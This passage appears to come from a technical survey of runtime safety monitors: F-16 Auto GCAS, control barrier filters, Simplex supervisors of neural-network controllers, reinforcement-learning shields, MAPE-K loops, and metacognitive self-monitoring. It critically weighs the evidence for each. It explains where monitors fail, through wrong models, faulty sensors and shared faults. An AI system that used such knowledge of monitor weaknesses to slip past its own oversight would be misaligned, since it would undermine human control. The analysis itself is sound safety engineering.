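The last three counts differ by one aircraft with one pilot, so the Laboratory's page probably omits one save. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet was a two-seater carrying two people. The higher count appears in what looks like the older text, which suggests that somebody updated the number but not the rest of the page. The latest count with a date is therefore 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by November 2023. A Laboratory article from September 2024, Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes the system without giving a count.

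A count of saves shows that the system acts in real emergencies, but not how many collisions it missed, how often it intervened needlessly, or how many of the 13 pilots would have recovered unaided. The unconscious student almost certainly would not have, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The Air Force had used historical accident rates to predict that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service, and the credited total passed that figure within about nine years. Either the system has done better than expected, or some of the pilots it is credited with saving would have survived without it.

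The count also isn't adjusted for flying hours. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, criticised an earlier study for listing accidents without flying hours. He obtained the hours himself, and the resulting pattern helped persuade the Air Force to adopt the system. The same adjustment would help now, but none of these accounts gives the rate of ground collisions per flying hour before and after 2014.

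Lockheed Martin's page attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber repeats both figures in 2024. If Auto GCAS works as well as its supporters believe, the share of deaths should have fallen by then, so the figures probably describe the period before it was introduced and don't measure its effect.

The Air Force installed the system in stages, so F-16s with and without it flew at the same time for several years. By 2016, more than 600 had it, mostly from production Blocks 40 and 50, while the older Block 30 aircraft were not due to receive it until 2020. Comparing ground collisions per 100,000 flight hours in the two groups, with some allowance for differences in missions and pilots, would be more informative than comparing rates before and after the system was introduced. Because such crashes are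 rare, the margin of error might still be wide.

### Blending instead of switching

Auto GCAS gives the aircraft either to the pilot or to the backup. This suits a last-second rescue, but a pilot who wants to fly along a boundary for several minutes would find repeated switching unpleasant. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It measures the safety margin h and permits only actions that satisfy

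dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it reaches zero. For example, if h is a robot's distance from a wall, α is 0.5 per second and the robot's speed can change instantly, the robot may approach at 10 m/s from 20 m away but at only 1 m/s from 2 m. The usual filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to what the primary controller asked for.

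Singletary and colleagues use a variant called Guardrails, which avoids the optimisation. At each moment it simulates the backup manoeuvre and takes the smallest margin that the two tests of the backup-set theorem produce, h_I. The command it sends to the aircraft is a weighted average,

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to affect the command. Far inside the safe set, λ is almost zero and the pilot has almost complete control. When λ is 0.25, a pilot command of 0.6 g and a backup command of 1.4 g combine into a command of 0.8 g. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has complete control, so the backup-set theorem applies and the aircraft can't cross the edge.

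They tested this in September 2024 on the VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. Over five flights they ran fourteen scenarios with limits on g-force, altitude and position, separately and in combination. The backup for the position and altitude limits was a level 180-degree turn. The pilot tried to break the limits, for example by pulling hard on the stick when the limit was 4 g, pushing down towards a floor at 18,700 feet, and banking repeatedly towards a boundary on the map during a ten-minute run. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude and position limits each time.

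With a hostile pilot, it is fairly clear what would have happened without the filter, so these tests are better evidence than a routine flight would have been. But fourteen successes in fourteen attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent attempts. Singletary is also the chief executive of 3Laws, which is turning this research into products. The VISTA can be flown by an AI pilot, but a human flew all of these tests.

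The paper reports "100% success", but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the *commanded* g-force, and the control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than its model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup. A more aggressive blend would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

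In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The model took airspeed as given and none of the limits applied to it, so the guarantee did not cover flying too slowly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the airflow.

### Neural networks under supervision

The theorem doesn't depend on the type of primary controller, so the same protection should work for a neural network. The usual arrangement is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified one when the system nears the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover.

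Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In each, the network and the safety software shared a computer but ran in isolated compartments, so a crash or intrusion on the network's side could not spread to the monitor.

The first system balanced a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The complex controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, and the backup was a standard linear controller. The system's state x consisted of two angles and two speeds. The researchers estimated the region from which the backup could recover as an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix of constants. The monitor switched to the backup when xᵀPx reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the value fell below 0.1, a gap that prevented rapid switching. When someone pushed the pole hard, the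 network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and steadied it before the network resumed control.

The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network took 3.98 milliseconds. Partly because this left so little time, the monitor checked the pole's current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could have carried the pole beyond recovery before the check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap but say that it never mattered in their experiments, probably because the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate.

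The second system was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor and measured distances with laser pulses (lidar). The monitor enforced three zones around obstacles. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person intervened. The rover stopped in time when it was driven at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved more, but the speed caps kept it off the walls and it finished the course.

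These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but Nesti and colleagues report no failure rates and no matched runs with the monitor switched off. In a normal run, the network never commanded a speed above 1 m/s, so the speed caps never took effect.

### Shields during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and some errors can be damaging. A shield is a monitor that blocks unsafe actions while the agent learns. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge each time it moves a step or waits. It is in the allowed set as long as its battery isn't flat, but it is safe only if it has at least as many units as there are steps to the charger. If it has 13 units and is 12 steps away, the shield lets it wait, because it would still have 12 units for 12 steps. The shield blocks a step away from the charger, which would leave 12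 units for 13 steps.

A shield changes what the agent learns. If the robot chooses to move away and the shield turns it round, training may credit the reward for turning round to the decision to move away. The robot then doesn't learn that moving away was a mistake, and its battery will probably run out if someone later removes the shield. The trainer can record the action the robot actually took, or add a penalty for each override. Even so, a robot that has never been low on charge has not learned how to respond to it, so the shield should normally stay on after training.

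### Letting the monitor use the network

A Simplex monitor can also be safe but nearly useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars whose monitor uses a conventional lidar algorithm. The algorithm provably detects any obstacle above a certain height, which rises with distance. If the neural network misses such an obstacle, the monitor stops the car. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for objects that the car would have passed.

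Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores all others. The researchers compared the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs per case. They simulated the network's failure to detect the obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road.

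| | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both monitors prevented every collision, and the lane information removed most of the needless stops. But when an obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither supervised car completed its route, because each run ended when the car stopped.

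In a second simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's position back to a planner, which could try to find a way around it before the monitor braked. The car completed 29 of 39 routes. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested the two forms of communication together in one system.

The safety proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that sensors don't fail and that the lane estimate is correct whenever obstacle detection fails. The last assumption is the most doubtful. The proof treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. In the simulated car, however, both outputs come from one network using the same camera and lidar data. Glare could corrupt both at once, and shared faults of this kind defeat many monitors.

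In Bansal and colleagues' equations, the probability of failure when a lane error and an obstacle error both occur is f₁ for Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex, where f₁ is the chance that a lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ is the chance that an uncorrected obstacle error does, and f₃ is the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability is 10% for Perception Simplex, about 51% for Synergistic Simplex, and 91% for the network alone. Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk of Synergistic Simplex marginal, but that depends on how rarely the two errors coincide, which they did not measure.

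### Requirements that no monitor can enforce

Some requirements are impossible for any monitor to enforce, however good its sensors. The computer scientist Fred Schneider explained why in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor that watches a system run has seen only a finite history, and it can justify stepping in only if that history already breaks the requirement, or is about to, whatever happens later. A monitor can enforce "never touch the wall" because every collision happens at a definite moment. But no finite history can prove a violation of "eventually deliver the parcel," because however long the van has been parked, it might still deliver the parcel tomorrow.

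If the van must deliver by noon, the monitor can detect at noon that the delivery is late, but by then it is too late to prevent the failure. For the same reason, a vehicle needs a safe set as well as a rule. The safe set contains the states from which the vehicle can still avoid a violation, and the monitor must intervene before the vehicle leaves it. Schneider's monitors enforce a policy by halting a program just before the forbidden step, but halting an aircraft's control program wouldn't bring the aircraft out of a dive.

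Other requirements compare several possible runs. Suppose a bank's software must give an applicant the same answer it would have given if she were a man. A monitor that only watches one run can't check this rule, because that run contains only the answer she received. Checking it would require running the software again with her sex changed on the application. Many ethical rules have this problem and are also hard to state precisely.

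### Wrong models and wrong sensors

For requirements that a monitor can enforce, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's assumptions and sensor readings. Suppose the car's monitor assumes braking of 5 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 3 m/s². The car now needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. The monitor starts braking 40 m from the wall, as designed, and the car hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s. If instead the road is dry but the distance sensor reads 5 m too high, braking starts at 35 m and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. In both cases, the monitor's calculation shows that the car can stop safely until it is too late.

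Engineers can require the safe set to be invariant for every braking rate from 3 to 5 m/s². The monitor then intervenes at 67 m on all roads, 27 m earlier than necessary on a dry one. Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose between a normal mode and a low-flying mode, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

Sensor faults need separate checks, such as whether a reading is plausible and whether each component is still sending its regular signal. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it stops intervening when a subsystem it depends on fails. This is sensible for the F-16 because its trained pilot is nearly always competent to fly it without the system, as pilots did before 2014. A car whose primary controller is an unverified network has no such pilot. If its monitor stops intervening, the network drives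 unsupervised, so the car needs a fallback that works without the failed sensor.

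## Feedback loops that manage ordinary software

A website has more room for error than an aircraft near the ground. If its pages take five seconds to load instead of one, some readers leave, but the site can recover within minutes. Its monitor can therefore repair faults after they occur, without the proofs used to keep an aircraft inside its safe set. IBM promoted repair loops of this kind in the early 2000s under the name autonomic computing. It wanted software that would configure, optimise, heal and protect itself, to reduce the cost of running complicated computer systems.

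Engineers usually divide such software into a managed system and a managing system, the terms used in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025). The managed system is the base layer and serves the users. The managing system monitors and adjusts it, usually through a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge). Garlan (2017), in *Self-Adaptive Systems*, credits the loop to a 2003 article by Kephart and Chess.

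### A news site during a traffic surge

Znn.com is a mock news site that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for experiments. A load balancer divides readers' requests among several web servers, which share one database. Suppose the site normally responds in half a second, and then a big story triples the traffic.

In the monitoring step, small programs called probes measure the response time, the bandwidth and the load on each server. The analysis step compares the response time with a limit of, say, two seconds. It finds that pages now take 2.5 seconds and that the servers are overloaded while the network is not. The planning step chooses between starting another server, which costs money, and sending plain text without pictures, which makes the pages worse. If it chooses the server, the execution step runs a script to start it, and the loop begins again by measuring whether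 the pages have become faster. When traffic subsides, the loop finds an idle server and shuts it down.

All four steps use the shared knowledge. According to *Embedded System Evolution in IoT System Development Based on MAPE-K Loop Mechanism* (2022), this knowledge includes the system's layout, past logs and policies. Only the policies, such as the two-second limit and a cap on spending, belong to the normative layer. Monitoring and analysis make up the monitoring layer, and planning and execution make up the control layer.

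A loop can fail because of bad timing even when every step works. If a new server takes 45 seconds to speed up the site and the loop runs every 10 seconds, the loop will run four times while the site is still slow, and it may start four more servers. Designers therefore specify how long the loop should wait after each kind of action before checking the result.

### Kramer and Magee's three layers

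In *Self-Managed Systems* (2007), Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee arranged self-managing software in three layers by how quickly each must respond. They adapted the arrangement from robotics.

The bottom layer, component control, contains the components that do the work. It also makes quick adjustments, as when a load balancer stops sending traffic to a failed server, and it reports problems it can't handle to the layer above. The middle layer, change management, stores prepared plans and runs the one that fits the situation, such as starting two servers when pages slow down. If no plan fits, it requests a new one from the top layer, goal management. Goal management produces plans from the system's overall goals, and this planning may take a long time. If a fire destroyed half of the news site's servers, this layer might produce a plan for serving every reader a smaller page from the remaining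 servers.

Component control corresponds roughly to the base layer, change management to the control layer, and goal management to the normative layer. Monitoring has no layer of its own, because each layer reports problems upwards. Goal management makes plans as well as holding the standards, which creates a risk that the invoice agent's fixed rules did not create. A planner whose only goal is to deliver pages within two seconds could meet that goal by sending blank pages.

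### How Rainbow chooses a remedy

Rainbow is a framework for adding a managing system to existing software. Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004) designed it to be external and reusable, because building new monitors and problem detectors for every system would cost too much. Its probes supply data to a model of the system's architecture, and one component checks the model against constraints such as a maximum response time. When the system breaks a constraint, another component chooses among prepared strategies. Engineers write these strategies in the Stitch language, which lets them specify how long to wait for an action to take effect and what to do next if it fails.

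The choice depends on a utility score, a weighted average of how well the system meets its objectives. *RAIDE*, a 2009 poster by Cheng, Garlan and Schmerl, gives example weights of 0.3 for response time, 0.4 for content quality, 0.2 for cost and 0.1 for a fourth objective. The score for response time is 1 for an instant answer, 0.9 at 500 milliseconds, 0.5 at 1,500 and 0 at 4,000.

If the score falls in a straight line between these points, a page that takes 2,500 milliseconds scores 0.3. In the poster's example, enlisting servers cuts the response time by 1,000 milliseconds, which raises the score to 0.5 and, with a weight of 0.3, adds 0.06 to total utility. Enlisting them is worthwhile if the score for cost falls by less than 0.3, since cost has a weight of 0.2.

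Switching to plain text is harder to justify with these weights. Even if it made the pages instant, the response score could rise only from 0.3 to 1, which would add 0.21 to total utility. If plain text lowered the content score, which has a weight of 0.4, by more than 0.525, the loss would exceed that gain. The publisher may not have realised that the weights would nearly rule out plain text in this situation. Numbers like these are part of the normative layer and are harder to check by reading than a rule such as "never pay an unconfirmed account".

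Garlan describes a version of Rainbow that defends a website against floods of malicious requests. It can absorb the flood with extra servers and simpler pages, block or slow down suspicious visitors, or make visitors prove that they are human. The system selects different strategies depending on whether its owner gives more weight to removing attackers or to sparing honest visitors inconvenience.

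### Testing Rainbow on the news site

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Rainbow self-adaptive system*, Cheng, Garlan and Schmerl (2009) tested Rainbow on Znn.com to see how well the site maintained its quality under changing conditions, how many resources Rainbow used while running, and how much work engineers needed to install it.

The first two concern Rainbow's benefits and overhead at run time. The team compared Rainbow with basic manual configuration, measuring quality by the site's expected utility to its owners and readers. They reported higher utility with Rainbow and low overhead. Their goal had been to show that it would use only 1 to 2% of important resources such as processor time.

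Garlan's slides also compare a run with adaptation to a run without it. Five clients sent requests for 30 minutes, with a two-second limit on response time, and Garlan concludes that adaptation improved overall performance. He doesn't name the system tested, so it may not be Znn.com, and one run of each kind doesn't show how much the results vary.

Comparing utility favours Rainbow, because Rainbow is designed to maximise it. The same team also built the framework and the website, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues made such a test easier by releasing Znn.com and their evaluation tools to other researchers.

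Manual configuration is also a weak baseline, since few people would expect an administrator to react as quickly as a program. One matched baseline could be a site with no managing system but the same total server-hours, spread evenly over the test. Another could be a single rule that starts a server whenever pages take longer than two seconds. If that rule did as well as Rainbow, the benefit would come from automation in general, and Rainbow's architecture model and utility scores would have added little at run time.

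Rainbow itself could also fail. *Testing the robustness of controllers for self-adaptive systems* points out that researchers had done very little to check what happens when the managing system has design faults. It proposes sending altered probe readings to the controller, and tries this on Rainbow. If a broken probe reports that every server is idle, the loop may shut servers down during a surge.

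### The work of installing it

For the engineering side, the poster gives the hours that Rainbow took to install on Znn.com and on a second system, TalkShoe.

| Task | Znn.com (person-hours) | TalkShoe (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting monitors and controls | 12.9 | 56.1 |
| Modelling the system | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Writing strategies in Stitch | 8.5 | 21.3 |
| Integration and small changes | 8.2 | 2.7 |
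| Total | 34.0 | 93.4 |

Cheng and colleagues say that engineers usually need many months to add such features, far more than these totals. However, no second team added the same features to either site without Rainbow for comparison. The hours also leave out the work of building Rainbow, and leaving it out is reasonable only if many systems use Rainbow.

Connecting the monitors and controls was the largest task on both systems and took 60% of the time on TalkShoe. This work depends on the managed system, so a reusable framework can't remove it.

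A commercial system provided a better comparison. Cámara, Correia and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving an Adaptive Industrial Software System to Use Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation*, worked with the Portuguese company Critical Software to integrate Rainbow into a product that already adapted by itself. *Incorporating Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation into an Adaptive Industrial Software System* (Camara, Correia and colleagues, 2015) compares the new version with the built-in mechanism and reports that the new version was easier to maintain and extend. Both versions had a feedback loop, so the comparison isolates the effect of moving the loop outside the program. The evidence comes from only one product, and two of Rainbow's creators were on the research team.

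### What 96 papers claimed

In *Claims and Supporting Evidence for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2012), Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues examined how well the field as a whole supported its claims. They started with 124 papers from a 2008 book and the 2006 to 2011 meetings of SEAMS, a symposium on self-managing software, and kept the 96 that dealt with engineering or applications. Two researchers and two pairs of master's students reviewed each paper, then met for 20 minutes to agree on what to record.

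The most common concerns in the papers were flexibility (31% of all concerns), reliability (29%) and performance (27%). Researchers expected self-adaptation to benefit 85% of the quality attributes they considered and to harm 15%. The expected harm was nearly always to performance, because a managing system uses computing time.

The evidence came from simple or toy examples in 51% of the papers and from discussion in the other 49%. No paper contained industrial evidence, 66% mentioned no limitations, and only two supplied all the material needed to repeat the work. Self-adaptation may still have made many of these systems more reliable, but the papers gave readers little way to tell.

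Weyns and colleagues name several weaknesses in their study. Students did much of the reviewing, although established researchers assessed the same papers and the students improved with practice. Reviewers may have been biased, which the team tried to limit by having six people read each paper independently. The sample also came mostly from one venue, which was a workshop until 2010. Workshop papers often describe early work, so they may understate the evidence in the field.

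Evidence of use in industry has since appeared, but it comes from a survey. *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) draws on answers from 62 practitioners in 16 countries who work with self-adaptive systems. The full report, *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), says that nobody had systematically described industrial practice before.

The survey shows that companies use feedback loops outside the laboratory. It covered their reasons, methods and difficulties, so it can't show how often the systems would have failed without the loops. Its respondents work with self-adaptation, so it probably also leaves out companies that tried it and gave up.

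### An experiment with 24 designers

A common argument for layered designs is that a separate loop is easier to build correctly than checks scattered through the program. *Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* goes further, arguing that designers must treat feedback loops as "first-class entities", meaning visible parts of the design. In the 2012 literature study, however, 30% of the papers interwove the managing system with the managed system, while 70% kept the two strictly separate.

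In *Do external feedback loops improve the design of self-adaptive systems?*, Weyns, Iftikhar and Söderlund (2013) tested the argument in a controlled experiment with 24 final-year master's students in software engineering. The experiment compared designs that used external feedback loops with designs that built the adaptation into the program.

The researchers measured the students' productivity, the density of faults in the designs, and two kinds of complexity. Designs with external loops had less complicated control flow (the branching paths a program can follow) and a lower density of faults, and the students worked more productively. The researchers found no evidence that external loops reduced the other kind of complexity, that of the activities in the design.

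This is better evidence than a demonstration, because the experiment compared two ways of building adaptation into software instead of comparing adaptation with nothing. But the faults were mistakes in the students' designs, and the experiment did not test whether finished systems failed less often in use. A design with fewer faults will probably run more reliably, but it could lose that advantage if the external monitor received poor data or reacted too slowly.

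The participants were students, which also limits how far the result applies. Experienced engineers might handle interwoven checks better, which would shrink the difference. On the other hand, the assignment had to be small enough for an experiment, and interwoven checks may cause more trouble in a large program that several teams maintain for years.

*Assessing the benefits of search-based approaches when designing self-adaptive systems* reports a quasi-experiment that also used 24 graduate students. It tested whether automated search helps people design self-adaptive systems, so it does not replicate the result on external loops.

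### The same loop around a robot

*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, from April 2026, extends the loop to agents that control robots. It places a governance layer between the agent, which proposes actions, and the software that carries them out. Three of the layer's components correspond to steps of MAPE-K. The Execution Watcher monitors the robot's actions, the Policy Guard analyses whether they comply with the rules, and the Recovery Manager plans what to do if they do not. The shared knowledge consists of the rules, recovery strategies and a profile of each place where the robot may work.

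In the paper's example, a robot fetches an object from a workspace it shares with people. Before it starts, the Policy Guard approves the grasping action but reduces its force and speed. When a person approaches, the Execution Watcher detects them, and the system pauses and calls in a human supervisor. The robot resumes once the area is clear. If its grip then becomes unstable, the Recovery Manager starts a routine to reposition the object safely.

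The researchers tested the design in 1,000 randomised simulated trials and compared it with five baselines. One was modelled on AutoRT, in which a language model filters out proposals that break a "robot constitution", and another on RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan in two stages before the robot carries it out.

The governance layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. Other methods that check actions beforehand did equally well, so this result is no reason to prefer the new design. The governance layer did better when conditions changed after an action had begun. Without it, the robot always continued unsafely; with it, the robot did so in 22.2% of cases. The layer detected 61.3% of violations during execution, while the baselines detected none, and 90.7% of its recoveries succeeded.

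The detection rate mostly reflects the researchers' settings. They gave the simulated watcher a 30, 50, 70 or 90% chance of noticing a violation, depending on the environment, with each environment equally likely. These chances average 60%, so a result close to the reported 61.3% was almost certain before the trials began. The researchers attribute the extra 1.3 points to violations that lasted long enough for the watcher to get a second chance to notice them. When they varied the setting from 0 to 100%, the detection rate rose from 0 to 96.4%, and the amount of unsafe continuation also changed.

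These trials therefore show what a watcher of a given quality would achieve, but not how good a watcher engineers can build. A real watcher would have to recognise a person from camera images or an unstable grip from force readings, and its catch rate would have to be measured. The comparison with the baselines is also uninformative, because a method that checks a plan only before it starts can't detect a problem that arises later, so it was bound to score zero.

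The paper also proves that no command can reach the robot without passing through the governance layer, as long as the layer is the only route. The logs of 240,000 decisions contained no exceptions. But the layer can still approve an action by mistake, which is presumably how 3.8% of unauthorised actions got through.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* mainly argues for keeping rules outside the agent on engineering grounds, since a company could then move a robot from a simulator to a busy warehouse by changing the profile. To find out whether separation itself improves safety at run time, researchers could compare the separate watcher with an equally good one inside the agent's own program. Testing the engineering benefit would require a study more like the one with 24 students. Engineers would adapt the same robot to a new workplace, half with the rules inside the agent and half with the rules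 outside, and researchers would count the hours and mistakes.

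## Self-monitoring inside learning agents

The feedback loops around websites and robots adjust software whose behaviour engineers programmed. A learning agent learns much of its behaviour from experience, which can go out of date. In 2005 Michael Anderson and Don Perlis proposed the metacognitive loop, a monitor that checks whether what the agent has learned still works.

An agent with a metacognitive loop predicts the results of its actions. When a result differs from its prediction, it notes the anomaly, assesses what may be wrong and what it could do, and puts a response into effect. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, illustrate the need with a robot from the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American competition for driverless vehicles. The robot ran into a fence that it could not see and kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save its motors.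 A monitor that knew nothing about fences could still have raised an alarm, because the robot was trying to drive forward and its position wasn't changing.

They argue for monitoring the system instead of the world because nobody can list in advance everything in the world that might change, whereas a system has only a few measures of its own performance. They acknowledge that the loop won't detect a new reward in a place the agent has learned to avoid, because the agent's performance doesn't fall.

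### A learner whose rewards change

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a value for every move from every square of a grid, and after each move it corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the current square, a is the move, r is the reward, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best move b from the next square, s′. The learning rate α was 0.5, and γ, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9. The agent made the highest-valued move 95% of the time and a random move the other 5%, so that it kept exploring.

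The grid had 64 squares and a reward in each of two opposite corners, for example 10 in one and −10 in the other. After reaching either corner, the agent restarted from a random square. It had 10,000 moves to learn a good policy (a rule for choosing moves). The researchers then changed the rewards without warning and gave the agent another 10,000 moves. They tested 22 changes, with 20 runs of each. The mildest swapped rewards of 19 and 21, which hardly matters, and the most severe swapped 10 and −10.

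The severe swap traps an ordinary Q-learner. Suppose the last step into the good corner has a value of 10 and no later reward counts towards it. The first reward of −10 cuts the value to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0, and another cuts it to −5. The agent now avoids stepping into the corner, but it keeps heading towards it for a while because squares further away still have their old high values. The opposite corner has become the good one, but the agent has learned to avoid it. Only a random move will take it there, and even from a neighbouring square the chance is 0.05 × 1/4, or 1.25%.

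The simplest monitor checked whether each corner gave its usual reward. When this check failed three times in a row, the agent erased its table and started again. This helps because an empty table doesn't steer the agent away from the opposite corner. But detection could take a long time, because after two bad visits the agent rarely went back for a third.

A more sensitive monitor also counted an anomaly when the wait for a reward was three times longer than expected, or when average reward fell to 85% of its expected level. It reacted faster to severe changes but raised more false alarms. In some runs the agent used three or four policies even though the world had changed only once.

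Two variants kept the sensitive monitor but replaced the reset with extra exploration. After an alarm, the agent chose 80% of its moves at random. One variant held that share for 2,000 moves, while the other lowered it gradually over the same period. The most sophisticated version scored each anomaly by its seriousness. If three anomalies totaled more than seven points, the agent erased its table. Otherwise, it explored more for a while. It then waited 2,000 moves before responding to any further anomalies.

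The researchers scored each version by the share it earned of the best possible reward per move.

| | All moves after the change | Last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor, reset | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive monitor, reset | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Sensitive monitor, steady exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Sensitive monitor, declining exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
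| Graded response | 0.567 | not given |

On average, the graded response earned about 7% more than the unmonitored learner. The simple monitor's advantage grew with the severity of the change. After the swap of 19 and 21, the simple monitor did worse than no monitor because it threw away a policy that was still good. The graded response always did at least as well as the unmonitored learner, but after some severe changes it did worse than the sensitive monitor because it underestimated the problem and explored when it should have started again.

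As in the example of the thousand tasks, the monitor helps only if its true detections gain more than its false alarms lose. Anderson and colleagues measure both in reward. If a reset gains 300 units of reward after a real change and loses 50 when nothing has changed, the loop pays for itself as long as there are fewer than six false alarms per true detection. (This leaves out the computing time that the monitor uses, which was very small here.)

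The experiment supports the monitoring loop, since the agents had the same settings and faced the same changes with and without it. But the paper reports averages without any measure of uncertainty. The researchers also designed the graded response after seeing where the simpler ones failed, then tested it on the same 22 changes, so its thresholds may suit those changes unusually well. There was no matched baseline of an unmonitored learner that always explored more, so part of the benefit could come from correcting an exploration rate that was too low for a changing world. The ranking also depends on the period measured. Steady exploration came last over all 10,000 moves, but first over the final 2,000 among the versions with reported figures.

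The Maryland researchers later set out to build a general version of the loop that could attach to any host system, according to *RI*, a project page from UMIACS, the university's computing institute.

Zhang, Su and Li (2026) got weaker results with a hand-built monitor in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*. They trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, and disrupted the training by randomly reversing the signal for whether an action had turned out better or worse than expected. Their monitor cut the learning rate by 15% when the agent's return dropped sharply. Starting from 23 saved points in training, the monitored agent finished ahead of plain PPO 13 times and recovered more efficiently 12 times. Tossing a coin would produce at least 13 wins in 23 about one time in three. These counts don't support the abstract's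 claim of significantly fewer late failures than strong competing methods. The monitored agent did best after moderate collapses, recovering more efficiently than plain PPO in six of eight cases, compared with four of eleven after mild collapses.

### Three modules in a predator-prey world

In all these systems, a programmer decided how the agent should respond to an alarm. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) examines whether a neural network could learn to use information about itself.

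The agent moved around a one-dimensional loop 100 units long. At each step it could go left, go right or stay still. It gained 1 point for eating any of five food items and lost 5 for being caught by either of two predators, which moved at 60% of its speed. A danger zone also swept around the loop from time to time, and the agent lost points for as long as it stayed inside. The agent's network had three groups of units that updated at different speeds, so that it could track both a nearby predator and slower patterns. Every ten steps, a shared workspace passed information between the groups.

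Xie added three modules. The metacognition module estimated the agent's confidence, divided its attention among the three groups and measured surprise, the gap between the predicted and actual internal state at the next step. The self-model predicted the network's internal state five steps ahead. The third module produced a "felt duration", d, which was meant to rise when a lot was happening and make the agent care more about immediate rewards. It did this by changing the discount factor, the γ of Q-learning, to

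γ = 0.99^(1 + 0.1(d − 1)).

In the original design, these modules were add-ons. Training rewarded accurate self-prediction as an extra objective, and the network received the modules' outputs as additional inputs that it could use or ignore.

Each version had twenty runs, each with a different seed (a number that fixes the random events in a run), and was scored by food eaten per death. One control had no modules. Another had no modules but a wider network, with about 38,600 parameters, slightly more than the 37,400 of the agent with modules. A third kept the modules but trained them to predict random targets, to test whether any extra objective would help.

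Xie also built a changing world, where self-monitoring should be more useful. Predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food was poisonous but looked just like the rest, and the agent's observations were noisy and incomplete.

| Food eaten per death | Standard, 10,000 steps | Standard, 50,000 steps | Changing, 10,000 steps | Changing, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-monitoring | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
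| Add-on modules | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Redesigned modules | not run | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Wider network, no modules | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Modules with random targets | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The add-on modules made no significant difference in any of the four tests. In the standard world after 10,000 steps, the agent ate 0.75 items per death with them and 0.74 without. The three update speeds didn't measurably help either, since an agent with a single speed scored 0.87 in the same test. The task may not have rewarded any refinement of this kind, which would make the modules' failure less surprising.

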